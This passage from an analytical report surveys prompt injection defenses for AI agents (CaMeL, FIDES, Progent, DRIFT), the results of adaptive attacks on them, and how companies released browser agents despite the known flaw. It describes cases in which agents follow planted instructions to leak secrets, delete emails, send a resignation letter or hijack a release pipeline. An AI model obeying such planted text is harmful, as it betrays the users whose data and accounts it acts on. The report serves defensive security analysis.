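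CaMeL needs policies as well as a fixed program because an address or a sum of money determines what an action does, whereas a name in a database is harmless wherever it ends up. These policies often require the user's approval. If Bob's real address is not on the trusted list, the user sees the same approval request as in an attack. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will approve them all.

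### FIDES, Progent and DRIFT

Other systems put the boundary in different places. Microsoft's FIDES gives everything an agent reads two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or private. When the agent combines material, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind from its sources.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent can read both the report and the secrets, and it may try to follow the instruction. But the secrets carry a private label, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so the code blocks the comment or leaves the decision to a person.

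The same labels can prevent leaks when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. Only Alex and Priya may read one message, which contains sales figures, and only Alex and Marco may read another. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own.

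Progent uses a model to write rules for the task, such as which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. DRIFT also starts with a plan based on the user's request, but while the agent works, a model judges whether the next action fits.

| System | How the agent chooses its steps | What limits its actions | What a fooled model can still affect |
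|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes the program before reading outside text | Code checks where each value came from and who may read it | Values taken from outside text |
| FIDES | Decides as it works | Code checks the labels on what the agent has read | Any action that the labels allow |
| Progent | Decides as it works | Code checks each tool call against rules written by a model | The rules, which the model can update during the task |
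| DRIFT | Follows a plan that a model made from the request | A model checks each action against the plan | The check itself |

### The cost in tokens and lost tasks

CaMeL's developers, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues, reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defense, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. They also reported that none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to prevent succeeded.

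Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, using mostly small or cheap models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 | 63.2 | 49.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
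| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5 | 78.9 | 59.6 | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 40.4 |

CaMeL suits models that are good at planning and programming. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent divides the work among four others. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This reduction therefore seems likely to keep shrinking as models improve.

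Some of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles tool results it never sees, whereas an ordinary agent reads each result before deciding what to do with it. Developers must therefore describe the exact form of every tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools.

A plan can also fail late, because CaMeL checks a policy only when the relevant action comes up, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues point out in *CaMeLoT* (2026). If an agent investigates a security alert at length and then tries to disconnect a computer without the required approval, the policy blocks that final step after the rest of the work is done. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and, if it fails, sends it back to the model for repair. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also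 significantly slower than defenses that only change the prompt or filter text.

The largest losses came on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended coding, shopping and everyday tasks. Ma and colleagues report that in AgentDyn's original evaluation, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. The attack success rate was also zero, which means little when no tasks are completed. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each setting. They did test Progent on two models, and it completed less than 7% of the tasks on both, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defense.

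ROPE, a defense built by several of the same researchers, did much better, completing 43.3% and 25.0%. It blocks an action only when a sensitive input, such as a payee, comes from untrusted text, and it does not fix a plan in advance. Its developers also ran this comparison, so the result needs independent confirmation. But the result suggests that much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from writing policies and planning without seeing untrusted data, and that tracking the source of each value may reduce completion fairly little.

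### Adaptive attacks on Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL

In 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that defenses that sit outside the model had been tested by their developers mostly with static attacks, and they chose Progent for an adaptive test. Progent's developers had reported that it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

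Narisetty and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on the one part of Progent that relies on a model, the part that writes the rules. The planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval, to try to get the model to loosen the rules. Both the agent and the rule writer ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. Averaged over three runs, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of scenarios without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%.

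The adaptive attack probably did worse because it was a poor attack. Its milder wording may have persuaded the rule-writing model more often, but it gave the agent less reason to act. Narisetty and colleagues tested a single template on only the first eight user tasks in each of three settings, and in one setting no attack succeeded even without a defense. They sell security tools based on the same approach as Progent, although they describe their result as preliminary. Progent reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

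Ma and colleagues tested more systems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker. The model used a ranked list of earlier attempts to propose reasons why some had worked, then wrote a new one. It had six rounds for each goal, and its only feedback was each text's success rate. The table gives attack success rates (%) over 389 scenarios, first for AgentDojo's static attack and then for this adaptive attack.

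| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6 / 52.4 | 8.2 / 7.7 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9 / 8.7 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 / 34.7 | 1.5 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 9.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 22.6 / 16.5 | 2.8 / 4.6 | 1.3 / 2.8 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 |

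The adaptive rate is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues made the attacker return a new text even when an old one worked better. The adaptive attacker at least doubled the success rate on every model against DRIFT, whose checks still rely on a model. It hardly changed the rate against CaMeL, where the few successes all came in the travel setting. Against PIGuard, a filter, it raised the rate from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini.

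This pattern fits the separation explanation, which predicts that a defense will hold to the extent that ordinary code makes the decisions. But this was a weak test of CaMeL. The attacker did not know which defense it faced and could only reword its text, which matters little when the planning model never reads that text. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would look for mistakes in its policies, indirect ways to leak information, or a user who approves everything. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once. CaMeL has therefore not faced anything like the October 2025 retest.

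*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly stronger result for ordinary code. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions through conversation. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, while a simple output filter, which blocks any answer containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the test was almost certain to favor the filter, because the scoring, like the filter, only detected text that appeared word for word. If an attacker had made the model spell a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it.

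### How text becomes trusted between agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but companies increasingly connect several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent divides up the work, another reads a database and a third sends messages. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

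The first two agents followed their programs correctly. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with its planted text, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the attacker's words and added a line to its program that emailed the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original authors, prove that this problem arises whenever at least one tool returns untrusted text and agents can freely use a tool's result in a request to another agent. Under those conditions, some user request will let the untrusted text change the system's plan. Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction input. In 949 scenarios per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL,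 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate inputs. The attacks were static, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense.

### What defenses outside the model leave open

These systems don't check whether a text is true, so a planted document can still lead to a false summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly left this problem out of their goals.

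Attackers can also choose values inside an action that the user wants. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill on which an attacker has changed the account number. A policy that blocks payments to accounts named in files would stop this payment, but it would also block honest bills. Of the 57 user tasks in Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo test, 36 named an action but left details such as the recipient to outside text, and another four left the action itself open. The wrong value can also satisfy a policy. In Bob's case, the planted text could name another document that Bob may read, and if the policy allowed both documents, checks on sources or readers would not detect the swap.

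Side channels leak information through what a program does, even when it never sends the information itself. For example, if a program opens an outside web page only when a private file contains a certain word, whoever runs the page learns whether the word is there. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side-channel leaks against its own system, one through an indirect dependency between values and the other through an error that the attacker could trigger.

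Labels can be wrong. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft says GitHub's labels mark everything in a private code repository as trusted, but an employee could have copied a stranger's bug report into it. All these systems also treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so they give no protection when someone pastes in text containing an attack.

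Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the steps depend on what the agent reads. An agent that fixes reported bugs has to read the reports before it can decide which file to change. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass back a few kinds of information that cannot contain a command, such as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. The paper's shopping agent turns each customer review into two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is.

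In Jacob and colleagues' three case studies, attack success fell to zero and the agents remained useful. A dishonest review can still earn a high score and influence the purchase, which they do not count as prompt injection. Under their method, an attacker can no longer command the agent but can still mislead it. This is a large improvement, but the method does not help with tasks that depend on the full meaning of a text.

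### Who had deployed such designs by late 2026

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large company that has released one. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. It also worked with its subsidiary GitHub to build similar checks into Copilot CLI, a programming agent, where they are also off by default and cover only some of the tools. A smaller company, Archestra, promotes the two-model design for its own agent platform.

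Microsoft wrote in May that most agents in use relied on a warning in the prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions. It gave no figures and was introducing its labeling software as an alternative, but the claim is plausible because the software takes so much work to adopt. To connect a new set of tools, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels on, and write or choose a policy.

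The extra tokens are unlikely to be the main obstacle. A bank, for example, could afford a threefold increase if the agent remained useful and safe. For general-purpose assistants, lost function is a better explanation, because companies sell them on the promise that they can handle anything in an inbox or on a web page. According to a paper quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. The paper recommends building agents that do less.

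Lost functionality does not explain every case, however. One of Microsoft's rules stops an agent from posting publicly once it has read both untrusted text and private code. The rule blocks a known attack on programming agents, and it does not interrupt an agent that works only on public code or only on private code. It should rarely inconvenience most users, yet it is off by default. The commercial explanation predicts this, but the software is also unfinished, and a careful company might leave the rule off for that reason. How long it stays off will be better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than its status in the first few months.

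## ChatGPT plugins to ChatGPT Atlas: agents released with the flaw acknowledged

Products that companies released knowing about prompt injection are better evidence for the commercial explanation than Microsoft's default settings. In early 2023, within months of the flaw being named, Microsoft and OpenAI connected chatbots to the web and to other companies' services. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released agents that operate a web browser, and both warned users that attacks would sometimes succeed.

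### Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins in early 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. "A race starts today," said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft reveals new search engine and browser with AI copilot*. Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%. Nadella also said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*.

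Microsoft gradually let people in from a waiting list. Within about three weeks, researchers had shown that if a user allowed Bing Chat to see open web pages, text planted in one of them could make it try to get personal information out of the user and pass it to the attacker. Willison (2023) wrote that letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

On 23 March, OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, testers had already found that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent email. OpenAI said these findings were one reason for starting with a small number of developers and paying subscribers.

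OpenAI also limited its own plugins. The browsing plugin could request pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that the limit on browsing did not remove every risk. A page request can still carry stolen data in its URL, as in the later attack on Superhuman's email assistant.

Third-party plugins were harder to contain. In his April 2023 article *Prompt injection*, Willison noted that OpenAI kept browsing and code separate from the other plugins, presumably to stop attacks that combined them. He worried most about the growing number of combinations among the rest. Johann Rehberger soon demonstrated a simple attack through a plugin. He added instructions to the transcript of one of his YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT for a summary. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, ChatGPT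 followed the instructions, telling a joke and calling itself a genie.

OpenAI therefore knew about the flaw and had reproduced it in testing when it released plugins with partial limits. At the time, nobody had published a defense that later proved sound, and most of the agents had far more ability to read content than to take actions.

### Claude for Chrome and Atlas in 2025

Browser agents can also click, type and fill in forms, often on sites where the user is logged in, so they almost always have all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

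Anthropic began with a pilot for 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, a fake email from the user's employer contained a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people.

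The safeguards combined defenses inside and outside the model:

- Users chose which sites Claude could access.
- Claude asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data.
- Anthropic blocked financial sites and some other categories entirely.
- New instructions told the model how to handle sensitive requests, and classifiers looked for suspicious ones.

Anthropic ran all the tests in an experimental autonomous mode that skips most confirmations, so a careful user of the default mode might have stopped some attacks. Willison (2025) nevertheless called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea.

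OpenAI moved faster, releasing its Atlas browser to all Mac users on 21 October 2025, although only paying users got the agent, as a preview. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data, and that the safeguards "will not stop every attack". The announcement included no attack success rate.

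The next day Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended using the agent's logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) welcomed the logged-out mode but objected that OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users. When he tried the agent on GitHub and a banking site, it kept working on both after he switched to another application.

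Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the Atlas agent did (Fortune, 2025). In December, OpenAI described an attack that its automated attacker had found. An email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

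OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against prompt injection attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. But two months after the launch, while continuing to offer Atlas, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the agent "expands the security threat surface".

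### What happened to the failure rates

Anthropic later published two more sets of figures for its browser agent. The table shows attack success rates. In the rows from November 2025 onward, the rates are percentages of the attacks that reached the model.

| Date | Attacks | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
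| November 2025 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Same | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4% on one test and 16.7% on the harder test Anthropic adopted later. Stronger attacks are the most likely reason for most of the gap, although the tests also differed in that the model reasoned at length only in the second. The November results also cast doubt on the August safeguards, which reduced the rate for an older model, Sonnet 4, only from 13.8% to 10.7% against the adaptive attacker.

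Both comparisons support the evaluation explanation's point that a low rate may reflect a weak test. When Anthropic released the extension to everyone on its Max plan in November, it wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

By August 2026, a newer model alone had reduced the attack success rate on the harder test from 17.6% to 3.8%, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request helped bring it to zero. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the few remaining successes as low in severity but still calls prompt injection "a moving target". As with the earlier 1.4% rate, later tests are needed to show whether the rate stays at zero against new attackers.

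These rates also exclude attacks on the software around the model. In July 2026 Constantin reported that any other extension in the browser could use six lines of code to forge a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, which could make Claude read the user's Gmail. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not have prevented this, because it was an ordinary programming error.

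Meanwhile, personal agents had become ordinary consumer products. By August 2026 Anthropic offered its browser agent on every paid plan, OpenAI was moving its own into the main ChatGPT app, and Google had announced an assistant connected to users' email, calendars and files.

### Competition and the timing of releases

The commercial explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence. One is that competition made companies release products sooner than they otherwise would have.

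The best evidence is an internal email from March 2023, in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just by starting first, and that the difference could be a matter of weeks. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* quotes the email, which The New York Times obtained, and draws on interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies, who said the companies became more willing to take risks after ChatGPT's success.

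This is direct evidence of haste, but the employees' objections were about disinformation, inaccurate answers and damage to critical thinking. Nothing in the story shows an executive hearing about prompt injection and deciding it could wait. We can reasonably infer that the same pressure applied to prompt injection, since Schillace's rule covered anything fixable. He may have assumed that prompt injection was fixable, which nobody had shown.

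The evidence for 2025 is thinner. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that OpenAI's confidential plan for the first half of that year, which emerged in the antitrust case against Google, set the goal of a "super assistant" that takes actions for users. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) notes that when Atlas came out, Perplexity already had its Comet browser, and Google and Microsoft had large browsers they could add agents to. Anthropic gave the arrival of rival browser agents as a reason its safety work was urgent. That explains why it wanted to learn from real users early, but a company that feared falling behind would have said much the same.

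Competition did not always speed up agents. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on important benchmarks, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT itself. In his memo, he shelved work on AI shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic took a year to move its extension from a pilot to general release, although it opened a beta to many more subscribers within a few months. It had said at the start that it needed to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release.

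### Money for research

The claim that competition diverted money from research on prompt injection has the least support. The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing power, and that those not working on language models increasingly received too little or none. But the teams named in the report made video and image generators. Work on prompt injection is work on language models, so it might even have benefited from the same policy.

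Companies also paid for much of the research that they would have neglected if the commercial explanation were right. OpenAI developed the instruction hierarchy, Google researchers helped design CaMeL, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the October 2025 retest. For Atlas, OpenAI trained some of its most capable models to act as attackers, and it spent more on automated attackers in 2026.

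It is still unclear whether the companies spent enough. OpenAI called protection against prompt injection one of its top priorities but published no budget for it, so outsiders can't compare that spending with what it spent on making agents more capable. A company could fund excellent security research and still spend far more on new features. The claim that companies would have spent more on this research without competition is, for now, an inference from how companies usually behave.

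### Protection that users have to switch on

The third claim, that companies kept defenses out of products because they made the products less useful, has the most direct support. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests an attacker could use to extract data from ChatGPT. Willison approved of it because ordinary code enforces the limits, so they hold even if an injection manipulates the model. But users have to turn the mode on. Stuckey said it "is not meant for everyone" because it reduces functionality and utility, and recommended it to people at elevated risk. Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

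A senior security officer said publicly that the company had a stronger defense but left it off for most people because it made the product less useful. Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL, which suggests why a company would hesitate to go further.

OpenAI and Anthropic also loosened some earlier limits. In October 2025 the Atlas agent could not download files. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas and move browsing into ChatGPT, with improvements that included downloads and support for logging in to accounts. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains the change as a way to offer a more capable browser. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* attributes the closure to a plan to concentrate on one app, so security does not appear to have been the reason. Anthropic stopped requiring approval for every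 action when it made its extension generally available.

But companies did adopt some defenses that limited their products. Anthropic's agent could not visit a bank's website during the pilot, and a browser agent that can't download files is plainly less useful. OpenAI also built a check called Safe Url into ChatGPT. It checks whether the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. The companies seem to have accepted limits that occasionally interrupted users but avoided those that would have changed the product's purpose.

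Lost utility also matters to users. Many would turn off a protection that kept an agent from doing what they asked, even if a charity provided the agent for free. The commercial explanation therefore also has to show that the company choosing the default collects the revenue from a convenient product while users bear much of the loss from an attack. That is true of these products, but it only establishes an incentive. Stuckey's statement does not show how much weight the company gave to revenue in its decision.

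### Growing used to a known risk

Rehberger's explanation is the normalization of deviance, a term he borrowed from studies of the Challenger shuttle disaster, in which an organization gets used to skipping a precaution. This can happen without anyone making a cynical decision. He argues that AI companies have come to treat language model output as reliable although they know it isn't, especially when an attacker is involved. More systems let that output trigger consequential actions, and because this usually goes well, vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human oversight altogether.

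Companies can more easily release agents with a known flaw when it has not caused a disaster. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He was still waiting for such a case in May 2026, when he wrote about Google's new assistant. The closest he had described was an attack earlier that year on Cline, a programming agent. A researcher had found that an instruction in the title of a bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's reports, giving an attacker access to the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline was slow to respond to his warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of the program. It only installed another AI assistant, OpenClaw, on users' computers, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something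 far more harmful.

Few known losses could mean that the defenses work, that criminals still find ordinary fraud easier, or that victims seldom discover how their data leaked. The record is not enough to tell these explanations apart. In any of these cases, a company would find little in its own accounts to justify an expensive precaution.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit the theory perfectly, because they said repeatedly that the problem was unsolved. But openness is a weak defense, since engineers on the shuttle program had also documented damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and the program kept flying. A better test is whether a company relaxes a precaution because of evidence or because nothing bad has happened yet. By that test, Anthropic's decision to drop routine approvals looks defensible, because it had run new attacks first and approvals were a poor safeguard anyway.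 When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent and slipped in a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. OpenAI published no comparable evidence when it announced that downloads were coming back.

### The case for releasing with a disclosed risk

A company can reasonably sell a product that sometimes fails. Cars and email both do harm, but people would be worse off without them. Anthropic justified its pilot by arguing that internal tests cannot reproduce the variety of real browsing, so an agent can't become safe without being used outside the laboratory. Browser agents are also useful. In December 2025 Willison, who remained deeply skeptical of them, used Claude's to find a forgotten setting in one of his accounts. The agent took less than two minutes, though he watched it "like a hawk".

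The chance that an attack succeeds on a given task is lower than the attack success rate, because most pages contain no attack. Suppose an agent meets a planted instruction once in 10,000 tasks. At a success rate of 11.2%, an attack would succeed about once in 89,000 tasks, and at 1.4%, about once in 714,000. That risk may be acceptable for a shopping list but may not be for a company's payroll.

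The figure of 10,000 is invented, and it is the weak point of this calculation. Nobody has published a reliable figure, and the real one would change over time. Attackers go where the users and the money are, so a product that is safe partly because few people attack it becomes less safe as it succeeds.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives a fuller defense of release. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie and be believed, but employers keep offering refunds. They cap the amounts and flag suspicious messages to limit the loss from any one mistake. OpenAI argues that agents need the same treatment, because the most effective attacks now resemble persuasion more than commands. One 2025 attack email, written as a routine follow-up about staff records, worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests that used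 a particular user request. Filters that classify inputs as attacks or ordinary text usually miss such messages, because recognizing them amounts to recognizing a lie.

The comparison is sound design advice, close to what the NCSC's David C recommended, but it works less well as a justification for the products on sale. An employer imposes the cap on refunds on every employee, whereas OpenAI made its strictest limits on data leaving ChatGPT optional. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* goes further and calls the comparison with scams misleading. One reason to agree is that a fraudster has to deceive employees one at a time, and they warn each other, while a text that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling every other copy until the company updates the model. The employer also loses its own money when an employee is tricked, but a tricked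 browser agent puts the user's money and mail at risk.

Disclosing the flaw helps users only if they can act on the warning. OpenAI advised people to stay logged out where possible, review confirmations carefully and avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to handle whatever is in their inbox. Users who follow that advice give up much of what the company advertised. That makes it much easier to defend releasing an agent to a few informed volunteers, as Anthropic did in its pilot, than to everyone who pays.

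### Academics with nothing to sell

Release decisions explain why millions of people came to use agents with a known flaw. They do not obviously explain why nobody fixed it, because many of the people who tried were academics with no product to protect. Ye and colleagues, who had no commercial reason to be pessimistic, found that models infer a text's source largely from its style. They expect defense to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly.

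A defender of the commercial explanation could answer that university researchers mostly adapt models that companies have already trained, as *ASIDE* did when it added its rotation to finished models. If the real solution is a model built from the start to keep instructions and data apart, only a few companies could pay for it, and in this view they preferred to spend the money on capability. This is possible, and the fall in Anthropic's rates shows how much a company can achieve by training against attacks on a large scale. But no published result suggests that a model built to separate instructions from data would be immune, and there is no direct evidence that a company rejected a promising design because of its cost.

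Academics have incentives too, since a paper that reports an attack success rate near zero is easier to publish than one that reports a partial failure. That could explain why weak tests lasted so long, but it belongs to the evaluation explanation, and it would apply even if there were no AI companies.

A cheap and complete fix would have been worth a great deal of money, which also counts against the commercial explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI limited their browser agents, interrupted their users and published embarrassing warnings because they had no such fix. A company that found one could have dropped these measures and offered the only agent that people could safely let use a bank account unsupervised.

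## Apple's delayed Siri: a company that waited

If commercial pressure explains why vulnerable agents reached the public, a company that held its agent back should have ended up with a safer one. Apple is the closest example. In June 2024 it promised a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could search a user's messages and act inside their apps. It released one in September 2026, about a year after Anthropic and OpenAI released their browser agents. But Apple seems to have waited mainly because the assistant did not work, so the comparison is imperfect.

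### From promise to release

Apple announced the new Siri at its developers' conference on 10 June 2024. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later gave an example of how it would work in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). A user could ask for the podcast a colleague had sent, and Siri would find it in their messages or email and perhaps act on it. Apple expected to release these features by December or, failing that, in the spring, and advertised them in the meantime.

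On 7 March 2025 Apple told journalists that the work would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to deliver the features "in the coming year". It gave no reason, according to a Reuters report quoted by Gruber (2025).

Apple presented the finished assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. According to Apple (2026), it can search messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen, search the web and take actions across apps. By 18 September it was on users' phones, and Klosowski (2026) was warning in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* that its extra usefulness required deeper access to their data.

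### Security or quality?

When Apple announced the delay, Willison wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". The new Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers, which he called the worst possible combination for prompt injection. On 8 March 2025, John Gruber went further in *Simon Willison on the Privacy/Security Risks of Personalized Siri*, on his blog Daring Fireball. He suggested that Apple might have promised something that no AI lab knew how to secure, and might never be able to release it.

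The evidence that poor quality caused the delay is much stronger. Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). Federighi had already complained to other executives that the features did not work as advertised. A later Bloomberg article, quoted in Tsai's *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (2025), says Federighi tried a test version on his own phone weeks before the planned release and found that many of the promised features failed, including a voice search for a driver's license number.

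Apple's executives gave much the same account in public. In The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), Federighi said that the first version worked in demonstrations but became unreliable "off the beaten path". TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) reports that Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the Siri team, said in June 2026 that Apple had built a working version on top of the old Siri, found it disappointing and started again. None of them gave prompt injection as a reason.

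Apple has not confirmed Willison's guess, but its silence does not refute it, because a company has little reason to announce that a flaw nobody can fix is delaying a product it still intends to sell. The original schedule is stronger evidence against the guess. Apple planned to release the assistant by the end of 2024, when nobody had a fix for prompt injection, so the flaw alone had not stopped Apple from planning a release.

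Apple did cite the danger publicly in 2026, but in a dispute over competitors' access to its devices. It did not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Apple said regulators would make it give rival assistants almost unlimited access to users' devices, although researchers had shown that attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary that would give rivals the same features as Siri AI, and said the European Commission refused. This is only Apple's side, and Apple has an interest in limiting rivals' access. The hijacking it described is also a risk for Siri AI.

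### How Apple checks an action

Apple explained its approach to developers in a conference talk, *Secure your app* (2026). Its engineers distinguished between attacks that change the details of an action the user wants, for example by redirecting a message meant for the user's mother, and attacks that make the assistant take a different action altogether.

The engineers advised developers to start with defenses outside the model, such as fixed checks in ordinary code, because it is easier to establish what such checks guarantee. They said Apple had used some of the methods in the talk when it designed Siri AI, but did not say which.

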